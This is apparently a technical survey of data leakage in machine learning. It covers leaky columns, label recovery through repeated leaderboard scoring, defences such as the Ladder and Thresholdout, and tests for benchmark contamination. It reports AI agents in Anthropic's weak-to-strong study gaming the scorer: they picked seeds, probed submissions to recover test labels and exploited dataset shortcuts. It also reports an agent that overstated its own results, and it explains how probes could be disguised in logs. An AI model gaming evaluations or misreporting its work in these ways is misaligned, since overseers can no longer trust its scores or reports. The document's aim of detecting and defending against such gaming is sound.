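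Suppose the label is 1 exactly when two binary columns differ (exclusive-or). If the four combinations are equally common, knowing the value of only one column leaves a 50% chance that the label is 1. Each column alone therefore has a correlation of 0, an AUC of 0.5, an L* of 0 and no mutual information with the label, so lowering the cut-off can't help. Together, the two columns have an AUC of 1.

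The trick also works with more columns. With five columns, any four look like pure noise. Testing every pair among 100 columns takes 4,950 models, every triple takes 161,700, and every group of five takes about 75 million. *audit_leakage*, the documentation page for bioLeak's scans, says the single-column scan can miss leaks of this kind.

A label can also leak through many features whose total determines it, and this easily happens by accident. Suppose the label is whether a student passed an exam, and the table includes the marks for each of its 25 questions. If the marks on k questions are independent and have equal variance, each has a correlation of 1/√k with the total. For 25 questions that is 0.2, so each mark looks like a weak feature, but the shares of variance the marks explain add up to 25 × 0.2² = 1, and together they determine the total completely.

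If the label only records whether the total is above average, a single part also has a low AUC. These figures assume that the parts follow bell curves:

| Number of parts | Correlation of each part with the total | AUC of each part for "above average" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

Splitting the label into two parts gets it below every cut-off in the first table except Driverless AI's notification level of 0.8. Catching a label split into 25 parts would take a cut-off of about 0.59, close to what legitimate features reach. In bioLeak's ovarian cancer case study, the gene most strongly associated with survival scored 0.167 (an AUC of 0.58) without anyone planting a signal. A cut-off low enough to catch a 100-part split would flag that gene too.

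### Leaks in a few rows, or in an awkward form

BestPetting reportedly used only some of its stolen answers. Suppose a model that is right 80% of the time also has the correct answers for a random 10% of rows. Its accuracy rises to 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 100% = 82%. On a test set of 1,000 rows, chance typically moves accuracy by about 1.3 points, so a two-point rise would be hard to distinguish from chance. If the labels are equally common, the correlation between the model's answers and the labels rises from 0.60 to 0.64.

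The column containing the leaked labels also looks weak. If it holds the true label in 10% of the rows and a coin toss in the others, its correlation with the label is 0.1 and its AUC is 0.55. Its purity is zero, because both values occur with both labels. Its AUC is 1 on the leaked 10%, but a screen can detect that only if it tests those rows separately.

A decision tree fitted to the deviation column in the eight-row table would catch the relation that correlation misses, as would the lookup score, so a flexible model is the better screen. Flexible models can also miss leaks, however. If a dataset alternates positive and negative cases, so that every even-numbered row is positive, the correlation between row number and label is almost zero, and a tree that splits on ranges of row numbers would need 999 cuts to separate 1,000 rows. A single extra column showing whether the row number is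 even would match the label exactly. Splitting identifiers into pieces such as last digits, prefixes and length before screening can therefore expose leaks that the whole identifier hides.

### False alarms

Columns with many different values can look informative by chance. If every row has its own identifier, a lookup table built from those rows is right every time, even for random labels. With two rows per identifier, the two labels agree half the time. The lookup is then right for both rows, and otherwise it is right for one of the two, which makes L equal to 0.75. For random labels split evenly in a large table, the expected scores are:

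| Rows per value | L | L* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| 50 | 0.56 | 0.11 |

The same effect inflates target encoding when categories are sparse. Building the lookup on one half of the rows and scoring it on the other corrects this, and random labels then give an L* of about 0. However, the lookup can't detect a leak carried by values that never recur. In DS2OS, for example, attacks occur in consecutive blocks of time. A model that can use the order of the timestamps will find those blocks in held-out rows, but a lookup of exact values may not. Fitting a small tree on one half and testing it on the other is better.

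A screen can also flag a feature that predicts well for a legitimate reason. *FAMOSE* (Burghardt, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that invents features for predictive models. One task was to predict whether a balance scale would tip left, tip right or stay level, given the weight on each arm and its distance from the centre. The agent multiplied weight by distance on each side and took the difference. This is the difference in torque, which determines the answer, and it raised the AUC from 0.914 to 1. A screen that deletes every column above 0.999 would remove this feature, although it expresses the correct physical law. An automatic cut-off of 0.85 is riskier still, because it could also delete many legitimate predictors that are good but not near-perfect. Someone should find out where a flagged column came from before it is deleted.

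### What bioLeak's simulations found

Korkmaz tested bioLeak's two target scans on simulated data with 500 rows and 20 features. In the first set of runs the original features had no relation to the label, so any success in predicting it had to come from a planted leak or from chance. The single-column scan, with its cut-off of 0.9, gave these results over 50 runs of each kind:

| Planted column | Runs in which the scan flagged it |
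|---|---|
| The label plus random noise | 50 of 50 |
| The average label of all rows from the same person | 0 of 50 |
| The average label of all rows from the same batch | 0 of 50 |
| A later value of a biomarker | 0 of 50 |

The results depend largely on how much label information each column contains. In the main simulations, the first kind of column is a copy of the label with noise of standard deviation σ = 0.3. Its AUC is Φ(1 / (σ√2)), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This gives an AUC of 0.99 and a bioLeak score of 0.98, safely above the cut-off of 0.9. The score falls below the cut-off once σ exceeds about 0.43, so the screen would have missed a slightly noisier copy of the label.

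Averaging the label over several rows mixes each row's own label with those of the other rows. Suppose each person has two rows and the labels are coin tosses. The average is 0, 0.5 or 1, and its AUC is 0.875, which gives a bioLeak score of 0.75. With three rows per person, the AUC is 0.81. Under these conditions, a column of averages cannot reach the cut-off, even though each average includes the label the model has to predict. Averages by batch can escape detection for the same reason.

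The biomarker column can reveal the label only if the biomarker is actually related to the label. In these runs it was not, so the scan's zero for that column was correct. The other two zeros were errors, so the scan missed two kinds of leak in this experiment.

bioLeak's second scan looks at the columns jointly. It compresses them into at most ten principal components, which are combinations of columns that capture most of their variation, and adds the products of pairs of components. It then tests whether a model built on these predicts the real labels better than shuffled ones. Without real signal, this scan raised an alarm in 74% of the runs with a planted column and 6% of the clean runs. Since the biomarker column carried nothing, a perfect scan would have reached about 75% plus a few false alarms. It probably found nearly every leak that existed.

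When Korkmaz added a real relation between features and label, the joint scan flagged every condition, including the one with no leak. The scan tests whether the features predict the label at all, which they do in any dataset worth modelling. A low p-value is evidence of a leak only if the features should otherwise be unrelated to the label.

The case study applies both scans to 2,015 ovarian cancer samples from 14 studies. Korkmaz added three leaked columns, which raised the AUC for predicting three-year survival from 0.717 to 0.810. The most informative was a copy of the label with a noise level of 1. The formula above predicts a score of 0.52 for this column, and it scored 0.54, well short of the 0.9 threshold. None of the three triggered a flag. The joint scan gave a p-value of 0.0099 for the leaky analysis, the lowest possible with 100 shuffles, and 0.27 for the careful one.

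Part of the difference between the joint scan's results may come from how the two analyses split the data, so this is weaker evidence for joint scanning than it looks. The careful analysis held out a whole study at a time, while the leaky one mixed samples from all studies, and the scan uses whichever split the analysis used. Korkmaz did not run the scan on the mixed split without the leaked columns.

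### What to add to a threshold

**Joint models on groups of columns.** The joint scan is useful on columns that should have no relation to the label, such as identifiers, row order, file sizes, the pattern of missing values and the spelling of placeholders. A flexible model trained on these alone should have an AUC of about 0.5 on held-out rows, and anything clearly higher needs an explanation. This would have exposed the fault in Edge-IIoTset if someone had read the columns as text. For columns that should carry real signal, grouping them by the system that recorded them helps locate a leak, but the result must be compared with what is plausible for the problem.

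Measuring accuracy separately by site, date, batch and position in the file can reveal a leak that affects only some rows. If a model is normally right 80% of the time, the chance that it gets all of 100 given rows right is about 2 in 10 billion. Small groups are less informative. The chance for 20 rows is about 1.2%, so with 50 groups of that size, at least one has a good chance of being perfect without any leak.

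Checking when each value became known needs no statistics and can find leaks that all the scores miss. For every column, a reviewer records when the value first appeared and whether anyone could have changed it later, then compares this with the moment of prediction. If the database keeps old versions, the safest method is to rebuild the table as it stood at that moment and compare it with the current table. Any column that differs contains later information.

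Ablation, which means removing columns and retraining, shows how much the score depends on them. On DS2OS, Chakravorty and Elsayed started with an F1 of 0.999 for attacks, which combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that are right. Removing the timestamp reduced it to 0.90, and removing the other identifiers and addresses brought it to the low 0.8s. The drop to 0.90 is better evidence against the timestamp than its L* of 0.998, because a column with a different value in almost every row would get an L* that high for any label.

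The next step in the same study shows that a column with a low single-column score can still be useful in combination with others. The final model used five columns and had an F1 of only 0.59. The version with an F1 in the low 0.8s differed mainly in having two more columns, the type of node accessed and the type of operation, whose L* scores were 0.025 and 0.015. Although these columns look almost useless alone, they seem to have added around 0.2 to the F1 when combined with the others. Chakravorty and Elsayed removed them because they regarded them as identifiers. That is debatable, since an attack detector might reasonably use the type of operation, and the scores are not enough to decide the question.

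Removing one column at a time can also miss leaks. In Edge-IIoTset, deleting any one of the four leaking columns leaves three others that identify every attack, so the score would stay at 1 and each column would appear unnecessary. Suspicious columns should be removed together, then restored one at a time. Even then, a drop in the score shows that the model depends on a column but not whether that dependence is legitimate, since removing a legitimate feature such as torque would also lower the score.

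### Features invented by language models

Screening matters more when a system uses language models to invent features, because it can try far more combinations than a person would. The papers on two recent systems of this kind report no leak check on the generated features.

FAMOSE, the system that found the torque feature, runs for up to 20 rounds of 10 steps. In each step the agent can write code for a new feature and measure how much it improves a model on validation data. As precautions, Burghardt and colleagues removed the label from the data that the feature code receives, told the agent not to use the label, and kept separate test data for the final score. They also recalculated the agent's results. In the balance-scale task, the agent had reported an improvement of 0.815 when the real figure was 0.090. An agent's claim that a feature is free of leaks would deserve the same scepticism.

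These precautions stop the agent from copying the label, but they do nothing about columns that stand in for it. One test task is to predict whether a bank's customer will sign up for a savings product after a marketing call, and the inputs include the length of the last call in seconds. That length isn't known until the call ends, when the customer may already have answered, so a model for deciding whom to call couldn't use it. FAMOSE scored 0.928 on this task, and the same model without new features scored 0.934. The comparison is fair because both had the column, but neither score measures how well the bank could choose whom to call.

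*FELA* (Ouyang, Wang and Fang, 2025) describes a team of agents that generates features from event logs, such as records of clicks or games played. Some agents propose ideas, others write the code, and "critic" agents check that both are correct and consistent with the data. The paper does not list leakage among the critics' checks.

Two parts of the design warrant such a check. First, the feature code processes the entire log together, and the paper gives no rule limiting features to events before the prediction. On an advertising dataset from the shopping site Taobao, the models train on six days and predict the seventh, so a feature such as "number of ads this user clicked" could include clicks from the seventh day. Second, the search's reward formula uses the test set, so the search may adapt to the data later used to evaluate it.

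None of this shows that FELA's features leak. The AUC rose only from 0.630 to 0.653 on the Taobao data and from 0.683 to 0.701 on data from a Tencent game. A feature that revealed the label in every row would have raised it much more. A leak that affects a small share of rows could still produce gains of this size, and the published scores alone aren't enough to rule that out.

Unlike inherited columns, generated features come with code that a researcher can run again. To test whether a feature uses future information, the researcher can delete every event after a row's prediction time and recompute the feature for that row. If the value changes, the feature used future information. The test needs no threshold, and it works even if the feature's correlation with the label is close to zero.

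## Checking whether repeated scoring has given away the answers

A solution can encode labels that were never available to it or its author. Each score reveals a little about the answer key, and if the optimizer uses that score to decide what to submit next, some of that information ends up in the solution. Screening the columns can't find this leak because the information comes from the scores rather than the data.

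### Voting with random guesses

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that needs no model and no data. An entrant submits random lists of yes/no answers and keeps the lists that score above 50%. For the final entry, the entrant gives each item the answer that most of the kept lists gave it.

Suppose the scorer uses n labels. A random list gets half of them right on average, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), which is 0.8 percentage points for 4,000 labels. The upper half of a bell curve lies on average √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations above the middle. A kept list is therefore right on any given item with probability

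p = 1/2 + 1/√(2πn)

For 4,000 labels this is 50.6%. One list with so small an edge is almost worthless, but the edges add up in a vote. With m kept lists, the number of correct votes on an item exceeds m/2 by m/√(2πn) on average, while chance typically moves it by √m/2. Dividing one by the other gives a shift of √(2m/(πn)) standard deviations. When m is much smaller than n the shift is small, and a small shift of x standard deviations raises the chance of a correct majority by about x/√(2π). The accuracy of the vote is therefore about

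1/2 + √(m/n)/π

With 200 kept lists and 4,000 labels, that comes to 57.1%, although the entrant has learned nothing about the task. On fresh labels the same vote scores 50%, because none of the scores depended on them. Collecting 200 lists takes about 400 submissions, or only 200 if the entrant also reverses every answer in the lists that scored below 50%.

Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 random labels, using 4,000 for the public score and holding out the other 8,000. The public score became strongly biased, while accuracy on the held-out labels stayed near 50%. The entrant didn't need to know which items counted towards the public score. An honest entrant who averages past models that did well on the leaderboard is running a mild version of the same procedure.

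### How much one score can reveal

Accuracy on 1,000 items can take 1,001 values, so one score carries at most log₂ 1,001, or about 10, of the 1,000 bits in a balanced yes/no key. Any procedure guaranteed to recover the whole key therefore needs at least 101 submissions. The most obvious method, changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rises or falls, takes about 1,000.

By this measure, random voting is inefficient. The attack uses 400 submissions to gain about 58 bits of information, which is equivalent to knowing 4,000 labels with 57% reliability.

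Log-loss, a common score for predicted probabilities, makes recovery easier. For each item it takes minus the logarithm of the probability that the entrant gave to the correct label, then averages over the items. An entrant can choose the probabilities so that every combination of labels produces a different average. Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, gives an example with two items and three classes, where the submitted probabilities lead to these costs:

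| Correct class | Cost of item 1 | Cost of item 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.02 |

If the scorer reports an average of 3, the total is 6. Only 2 + 4 gives that total, so item 1 belongs to class 1 and item 2 to class 2.

Whitehill tried this in the first stage of a 2017 Kaggle contest on cervical cancer screening, which had 512 test images in three classes and allowed five submissions a day. He probed up to six images at a time, because with seven he couldn't find probabilities that kept the scores for all 2,187 possible label combinations far enough apart. After 98 rounds he had all 512 labels, a perfect score and fourth place out of 848, without training a classifier. The final ranking used a larger test set, and those images made up a quarter of it. He had no information about the rest and dropped to 225th.

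Adding noise to the scores is not a complete remedy. *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (2021) presents attacks that still recover the labels from noisy log-loss scores.

### Picking the best of many

Scores can also mislead when nobody is trying to recover labels. Suppose an optimizer compares 150 methods on 1,000 items, and each method has a true accuracy of 50%. Chance gives each measured accuracy a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. The highest of 150 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 2.65 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner looks about 4.2 points better than it is. The number 150 is realistic, since Claude submitted more than 150 attempts at one problem in a study that Anthropic published in August 2026.

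| Equally good methods compared | Apparent gain on 1,000 items | Apparent gain on 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 points | 0.8 points |
| 150 | 4.2 points | 1.3 points |
| 1,000 | 5.1 points | 1.6 points |

These figures assume that the methods make unrelated errors. Real candidates often share most of their errors, which makes the effect smaller. Roth's seed-picking result is an example of the same effect on real tables.

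As the number of attempts grows, combining past submissions by vote raises the score much faster than picking the best one. On 4,000 labels, the best of 400 random lists scores about 52.3%, while a vote combining the lists scores 57.1%. With 2,000 lists, the figures are 52.7% and 65.5%. A correction for the number of attempts is therefore too small if the optimizer used earlier scores to build later submissions.

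### Ordinary search usually overfits less

An optimizer that is only looking for a better model learns less about the answers from repeated scoring than a worst-case attack would. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) gave Claude agents eight machine-learning tasks and let them query a validation score, in some cases for several hundred rounds, without showing them the validation examples. Scores on the validation data and on separate holdout data stayed close throughout.

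Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, measured the effect of repeated scoring in more detail. A small language model proposed up to eight changes to a classifier in each of 200 rounds, and the program kept the change that scored best on a fixed set of 2,000 items. About 19% of the accepted changes brought no improvement on 50,000 separate items. The final system's true gain over the starting one was still 7.04 points, and the reused set overstated it by only 0.43 points. When the reused set had 10,000 items, the overstatement was 0.15 points.

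An optimizer can use scores to compare methods or to work out labels, and which of these it did matters more than how many scores it received. A long series of scores alone is not evidence of a large leak.

### Anthropic's weak-to-strong study

In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues in which AI agents did both. The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong language model when the only available labels come from a weaker and less reliable one. The weak model stands in for humans who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

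Both models were small, with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters. In the main task they had to judge which of two chat replies was better. The score was the *performance gap recovered*:

(student's score − weak teacher's score) / (score of a student trained on true labels − weak teacher's score)

A method that does no better than the weak teacher gets 0, and one that matches training on true labels gets 1.

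Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel in separate sandboxes and shared findings and code. Wen and colleagues removed the true labels from the sandboxes. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a remote scorer, which returned a score called the performance gap recovered. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

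The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. In an extreme case of seed picking, an agent trained a model from many random starting points, kept the one with the best test score, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the cycle.

The agents recovered labels too. With yes/no labels, an agent can learn the label of one item by submitting two sets of predictions that differ only on that item and seeing which scores higher. The agents obtained labels for the five items whose predictions they estimated were least certain. This choice is efficient because learning a label gains a model half a correct answer on average if it is 50% sure of the item, but only a twentieth if it is 95% sure. Still, on a test of 1,000 items, five labels could raise accuracy by at most half a percentage point.

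Other tricks exploited patterns in the datasets. On a mathematics task, the most common answer to a problem was often correct, so an agent could ignore the weak teacher. On a coding task, the agents grouped the programs by which language model had written them and found which groups contained more correct programs. They also wrote tests and ran the programs to see which worked. Wen and colleagues had balanced the coding labels at every difficulty level to prevent shortcuts. They predicted none of these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones.

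Limiting the number of submissions helped only when agents were allowed around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, they rationed their submissions and still used the same tricks. Once an agent has a baseline score, each further submission can reveal a label. Recovering five labels therefore takes six submissions, and a limit of 50 would do little to prevent it.

The 0.97 may be partly inflated because the test set, though held out, was scored repeatedly, and Wen and colleagues describe it as in effect a validation set. Luck in selection probably can't explain most of the rise, though. To illustrate with invented inputs, suppose the test had 1,000 items, the models were about 75% accurate and the gap between teacher and fully trained student was 20 points. Choosing the best of 150 equally good methods would then add about 3.6 points of accuracy, or 0.18 on the study's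 scale, whereas the agents gained 0.74. Wen and colleagues ran the main search on the chat task because it was harder to exploit, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the team detected and disqualified the entries that cheated.

Transfer to other tasks is better evidence, and the results were mixed. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about double the human baseline for coding. Another leading method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse. The researchers could adjust settings for each new dataset, so even these scores aren't completely free of feedback.

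A trial with Anthropic's training system and Claude Sonnet 4 produced a gain of half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes the method in this trial as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. The trial is therefore weak evidence about whether the method that scored 0.97 would work at that scale.

The study also included tests on data from a different distribution than the training data, such as harder problems or other collections of chats. On mathematics and coding, the shortcuts passed these tests, plausibly because harder problems built in the same way contain the same patterns. For example, the most common answer can still be the right one. A test set from a different source is more likely to expose such a shortcut than one that is only harder.

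### Coarse scores and the Ladder

Rounding scores is a weak defence against the voting attack. Kaggle's usual five decimal places make no practical difference, and Blum and Hardt prove that the attack works whenever the reported scores are accurate to within 1/√n, or 1.6 points for 4,000 labels. If the scorer reported 50% for anything within 0.8 points of it, the entrant would keep only the lists reported above 50%, about 63 out of 400. Those lists have a larger edge, and their vote would score 57.6%, slightly more than before.

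Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder, limits how often the score changes. The scorer stores each entrant's best result so far. If a new submission beats it by more than a fixed step, the scorer reports the new result, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise it repeats the old one, so an entrant who submits a slightly better list can't tell that it is better.

The proof counts the possible records of feedback an entrant could see. With a step of 0.05, the best score can improve only about 20 times, however many submissions there are. The entrant therefore learns about the labels only through a short record of which submissions improved the score and by how much. There are so few possible records that the public labels are very likely to be representative for every model that could arise from them. For k submissions, the error in the best score is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3).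 With ordinary scores, the voting attack can produce an error that grows as √(k/n).

This guarantee is loose at realistic sizes. For 4,000 labels and 400 submissions, even the best choice of step only guarantees an error below about 21 points at 95% confidence. The method does far better in simulation. Blum and Hardt's practical version requires an improvement of one standard error instead of a preset step. Under the voting attack, its bias was no larger than expected from picking the best of the random lists. Only six or seven of 400 random lists set a new record, so the attacker has very little to combine.

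The Ladder also appears to do little harm to honest entrants. When Blum and Hardt used it to rerun a Kaggle contest on photo quality, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams, only a few places among the top ten changed. The original contest had shown little overfitting, so the rerun did not test how well the Ladder prevents it.

In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) later found an attack that does bias the Ladder substantially. His improved version adds random noise to the comparison and to the reported score. With n labels, its guaranteed error shrinks as 1/n^0.4 instead of 1/n^(1/3), ignoring logarithms, so halving that error takes between five and six times as many labels instead of eight.

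The Ladder also assumes that each entrant has one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of labels needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. Agents that share their results, as the nine in Anthropic's study did, should therefore count as one entrant with one best score.

### One-bit feedback

Scorers can go further and report only whether a submission beat the previous best. Bertran and colleagues gave their agents this one-bit feedback, and the agents matched or slightly exceeded the results they had achieved with full scores on all eight tasks. They also fixed the number of submissions and improvements in advance, which gives much tighter guarantees than the original Ladder. With T submissions, the j-th improvement can arise in at most N = C(T − 1, j − 1) ways, the number of ways to place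 the earlier improvements. The error at that point is at most

√(ln(2N/δ) / (2n))

where δ is the allowed chance of failure for that improvement. For 5,000 labels, 50 submissions, seven improvements and 95% confidence overall, the bound is 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. The observed gaps on the five classification tasks were between 0 and 1.9 points.

Sun and colleagues designed a stricter rule, REUSE, for programs that repeatedly modify themselves. The scorer reports to the program only which proposed change, if any, it has accepted. Before accepting a change, it tests whether the new version wins more often than chance would explain on the items where the old and new versions differ. The scorer divides one error budget, such as 5%, among all the sequences of decisions that could have led to that point.

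In the 200-round experiment, REUSE accepted no useless changes and gained 7.02 points with 2,000 items, almost the same as the 7.04 from keeping the best. It accepted 3.2 changes per run instead of 13. But small late improvements become almost impossible to prove. At round 100, after three accepted changes and with eight candidates per round, the budget for each comparison is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. If the two versions differ on 10% of items, a new version would have to be about six points better to pass reliably on 2,000 items.

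All these bounds assume that the labels reach the optimizer only through the permitted feedback. They don't cover a language model that memorised the test during training, or a shortcut that works on every item drawn from the same source.

### The reusable holdout

The Ladder gives good estimates only for the best submission so far. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, describe a method called Thresholdout that can answer questions about any model:

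1. The analyst submits a model or another quantity to check.
2. The program compares its average on the training data with its average on the holdout data.
3. If the two agree to within a threshold, such as 0.04 plus a little random noise, the program returns the training value. The analyst learns only that the two agree.
4. If they disagree, the program returns the holdout value with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
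5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

The noise limits any single row's influence on the answers, which is the idea behind differential privacy. For m questions, a budget of B disagreements and a tolerated error of τ, the number of holdout rows needed grows roughly as ln(m)/τ² × √B. The holdout can therefore answer a very large number of questions as long as few of them expose overfitting.

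Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the problem on 10,000 training rows and 10,000 holdout rows, each with 10,000 columns of random numbers and a random label. Their simulated analyst kept columns whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on both sets, though its true accuracy was 50%. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed within about 4 percentage points of the true accuracy. In a second experiment, 20 columns carried real signal, and the analyst still found a good classifier with Thresholdout. Both experiments used weaker settings than the proof requires, so they show that the method can work in practice but not that its formal guarantee held.

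Thresholdout needs a second labelled set for comparison. In a study like Anthropic's, where the agents had no true labels, the scorer would have to keep both sets.

### Checking a finished solution

When scoring has already happened without these protections, the most direct check is to score the solution once on a fresh set. An accuracy near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 3 points on 1,000 fresh items and about 1 point on 10,000. The random vote fails this check because its accuracy is 57.1% on 4,000 public labels but 50% on 8,000 fresh ones, a difference of more than seven standard errors.

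If the team changes the solution after seeing the result, it needs a new test set. If it scores many finalists, even once each, the highest score will tend to overstate the winner's accuracy, so the team needs another set to estimate that accuracy precisely.

Bertran and colleagues propose a check that needs no new labels. A language model describes the solution's strategy in a prompt of at most 128 tokens (short pieces of text). A new agent then tries to reproduce the result from this prompt and the training data, without access to the validation data. The prompt is long enough to describe a real improvement, such as "use a larger batch and this optimizer", but too short to hold thousands of memorised labels.

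To test the check, they gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise validation accuracy "at all costs". At 38 of 102 checkpoints, validation performance was more than 10% better than holdout performance. Reproduction fell short at all 38, and also at 6 of the other 64. These agents often trained directly on the validation data, a much cruder leak than recovering five labels from scores, so the perfect detection rate may not carry over to subtle cases. The check would also miss any shortcut that is easy to put into words, such as "choose the most common answer", because a new agent could reproduce it perfectly.

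### Reading the submission log

To look for label recovery, a reviewer needs the complete predictions from every submission as well as the scores. Several patterns deserve a closer look:

| Pattern | What it may mean | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Successive submissions differ on one item or a handful | Reading labels from changes in the score | A bug fix that affects few items |
| The changed items are those the model was least sure of | Recovering the most valuable labels | Retraining, which also tips borderline cases |
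| A small block of odd probabilities moves through the file, with equal probabilities after it | Whitehill's log-loss attack | Hardly any |
| Many unrelated submissions score near chance, then one jumps | Voting with random guesses | Early failures followed by a working model |
| The same code runs with many seeds | Seed picking | Measuring how much results vary |

If the log contains probabilities, retraining is fairly easy to tell from label recovery, because retraining shifts almost every probability slightly, while a simple probe changes only a few. If the reviewer suspects that the final entry is a majority vote of earlier submissions, they can combine the ones that scored above 50% and measure how often their majority agrees with the final entry. The score is a less reliable guide. Whitehill's score did not improve at every step, because some of the probabilities he used as probes made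 it much worse.

The reviewer should merge the logs of all accounts or agents that could share results and sort the submissions by time. One agent might submit the baseline and another the altered version, so neither log alone would contain both.

A careful optimizer can also disguise its probes. Suppose it already knows the labels of 200 items. It can change its answers to 100 of them along with the one it wants to learn, calculate how much the known changes should move the score, and attribute the remainder to the unknown item. The submissions before and after the change then differ on 101 items and look like the output of two different models. A log without suspicious patterns is therefore much weaker evidence that the answers haven't leaked than a good score on fresh labels.

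## Testing whether benchmark items were in the training data

A submission log covers only what happened after scoring began, but the test questions may already have been in the language model's training text. A tester checking for this contamination may be able to see the training text, the probability the model gives to each token, or only the model's answers. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluating language models, points out that this access determines what a detector can establish. It also recommends recording the time between the benchmark's release and the model's training cutoff. If the benchmark came out after the cutoff and its questions were new, they can't have been in the training data.

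Researchers usually judge these detectors by their AUC for telling items in the training data from items outside it.

### With the training text

The simplest method searches the training text for a test item's n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, and measures the share that appear. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats 8-gram overlap above 80% as suspicious.

A 40-word question contains 33 overlapping runs of eight words, and a verbatim copy matches all of them. Changing one word in the middle breaks eight runs and leaves 25, or 76%, so even a nearly exact copy can fall below the cut-off. The method depends on the leaked copy keeping the original wording, so it misses thorough paraphrases and translations.

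Embedding search compares passages by meaning. A model turns each passage into a list of numbers, and the search computes the cosine similarity of two lists, a·b / (|a| × |b|). For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96, and for (3, 4) and (4, −3) it is 0. The method works only if copies of an item score higher than different items. Paraphrases usually score high, but translations do so only if the embedding model handles both languages well. Two word problems with the same story but different numbers also score almost as high as exact copies, even though their answers differ.

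The LLM Decontaminator uses a strong language model to identify rephrased benchmark items. *EvalSafetyGap* describes this method as expensive and dependent on the judging model.

A match between a benchmark item and the training text is direct evidence that the text contained the item. But few developers publish all their training text, and finding no match doesn't rule out that the item was in data the tester couldn't search.

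### With token probabilities

Pretraining optimizes a model to predict its training text, so it directly raises the probability the model assigns to that text. The basic measure of this is perplexity, which for a passage of T tokens is exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p(x_t | earlier tokens)). It is low when the model predicts the passage well.

Ordinary, fluent text also has low perplexity. The Min-K% score, which Shi and colleagues introduced in 2023, therefore averages the log-probabilities of only the K% of tokens with the lowest probability. Suppose an item has ten tokens and K is 20. If its two least likely tokens have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, the score is −1.96. If they have probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, the score is −4.26, and the item is less likely to have been in the training data. The test relies on unseen passages containing a few improbable tokens, and passages made of stock phrases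 may not. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) also cites evidence that such signals may become much less informative at the scale of pretraining.

A 2023 test by Oren and colleagues uses the order of a benchmark's items to check whether the benchmark as a whole was in the training data. The tester computes the log-probability the model assigns to the items in their published order and in many shuffled orders. If b of m shuffles score at least as high as the published order, the p-value is (b + 1) / (m + 1). For example, if there are 99 shuffles and all score lower, the p-value is 0.01.

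This test needs no separate set of unseen items, since it compares the benchmark with itself. It assumes that the published order is arbitrary. If the benchmark's creators sorted it by topic or difficulty, a model could assign that order a higher probability without having seen it. The test will also miss contamination if the model was trained on the items one by one in a different order.

CoDeC measures whether other examples help the model predict an item. For each item x, the tester computes

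Δ(x) = log p(x after examples) − log p(x alone)

The contamination score is the share of items for which Δ is negative. If examples make 70 of 100 items less likely, the score is 70%. The method assumes that examples make items more likely if the benchmark is new to the model, and less likely if the model was trained on those items. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) used CoDeC to audit the datasets on which it compared reasoning methods.

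### With outputs only

A tester who sees only a model's answers can give it part of an item and check whether it completes the rest. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with mathematics benchmarks. Their strictest statistic is the share of endings the model reproduces exactly. A looser one, ROUGE-L, measures the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the model's ending and the real one. If the model gets one word wrong in a five-word ending, the ending is not an exact match, but its ROUGE-L is 0.8.

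These are the exact-match rates for two models of similar size:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 60% shown | Llama3.1-8B, 60% shown | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 80% shown | Llama3.1-8B, 80% shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% | 65.8% | 17.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% | 56.7% | 13.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 10.0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

The method assumes that the ending of a problem is too specific to guess. This isn't always true when models are given 80% of the problem, since the right-hand columns show that both models completed some problems from the newest benchmarks. Qwen's completion rate on MATH-500 when given only 60% is hard to explain without memorisation. A low rate is weaker evidence that a benchmark wasn't in the training data, because a model can remember an answer without remembering how the question was worded.

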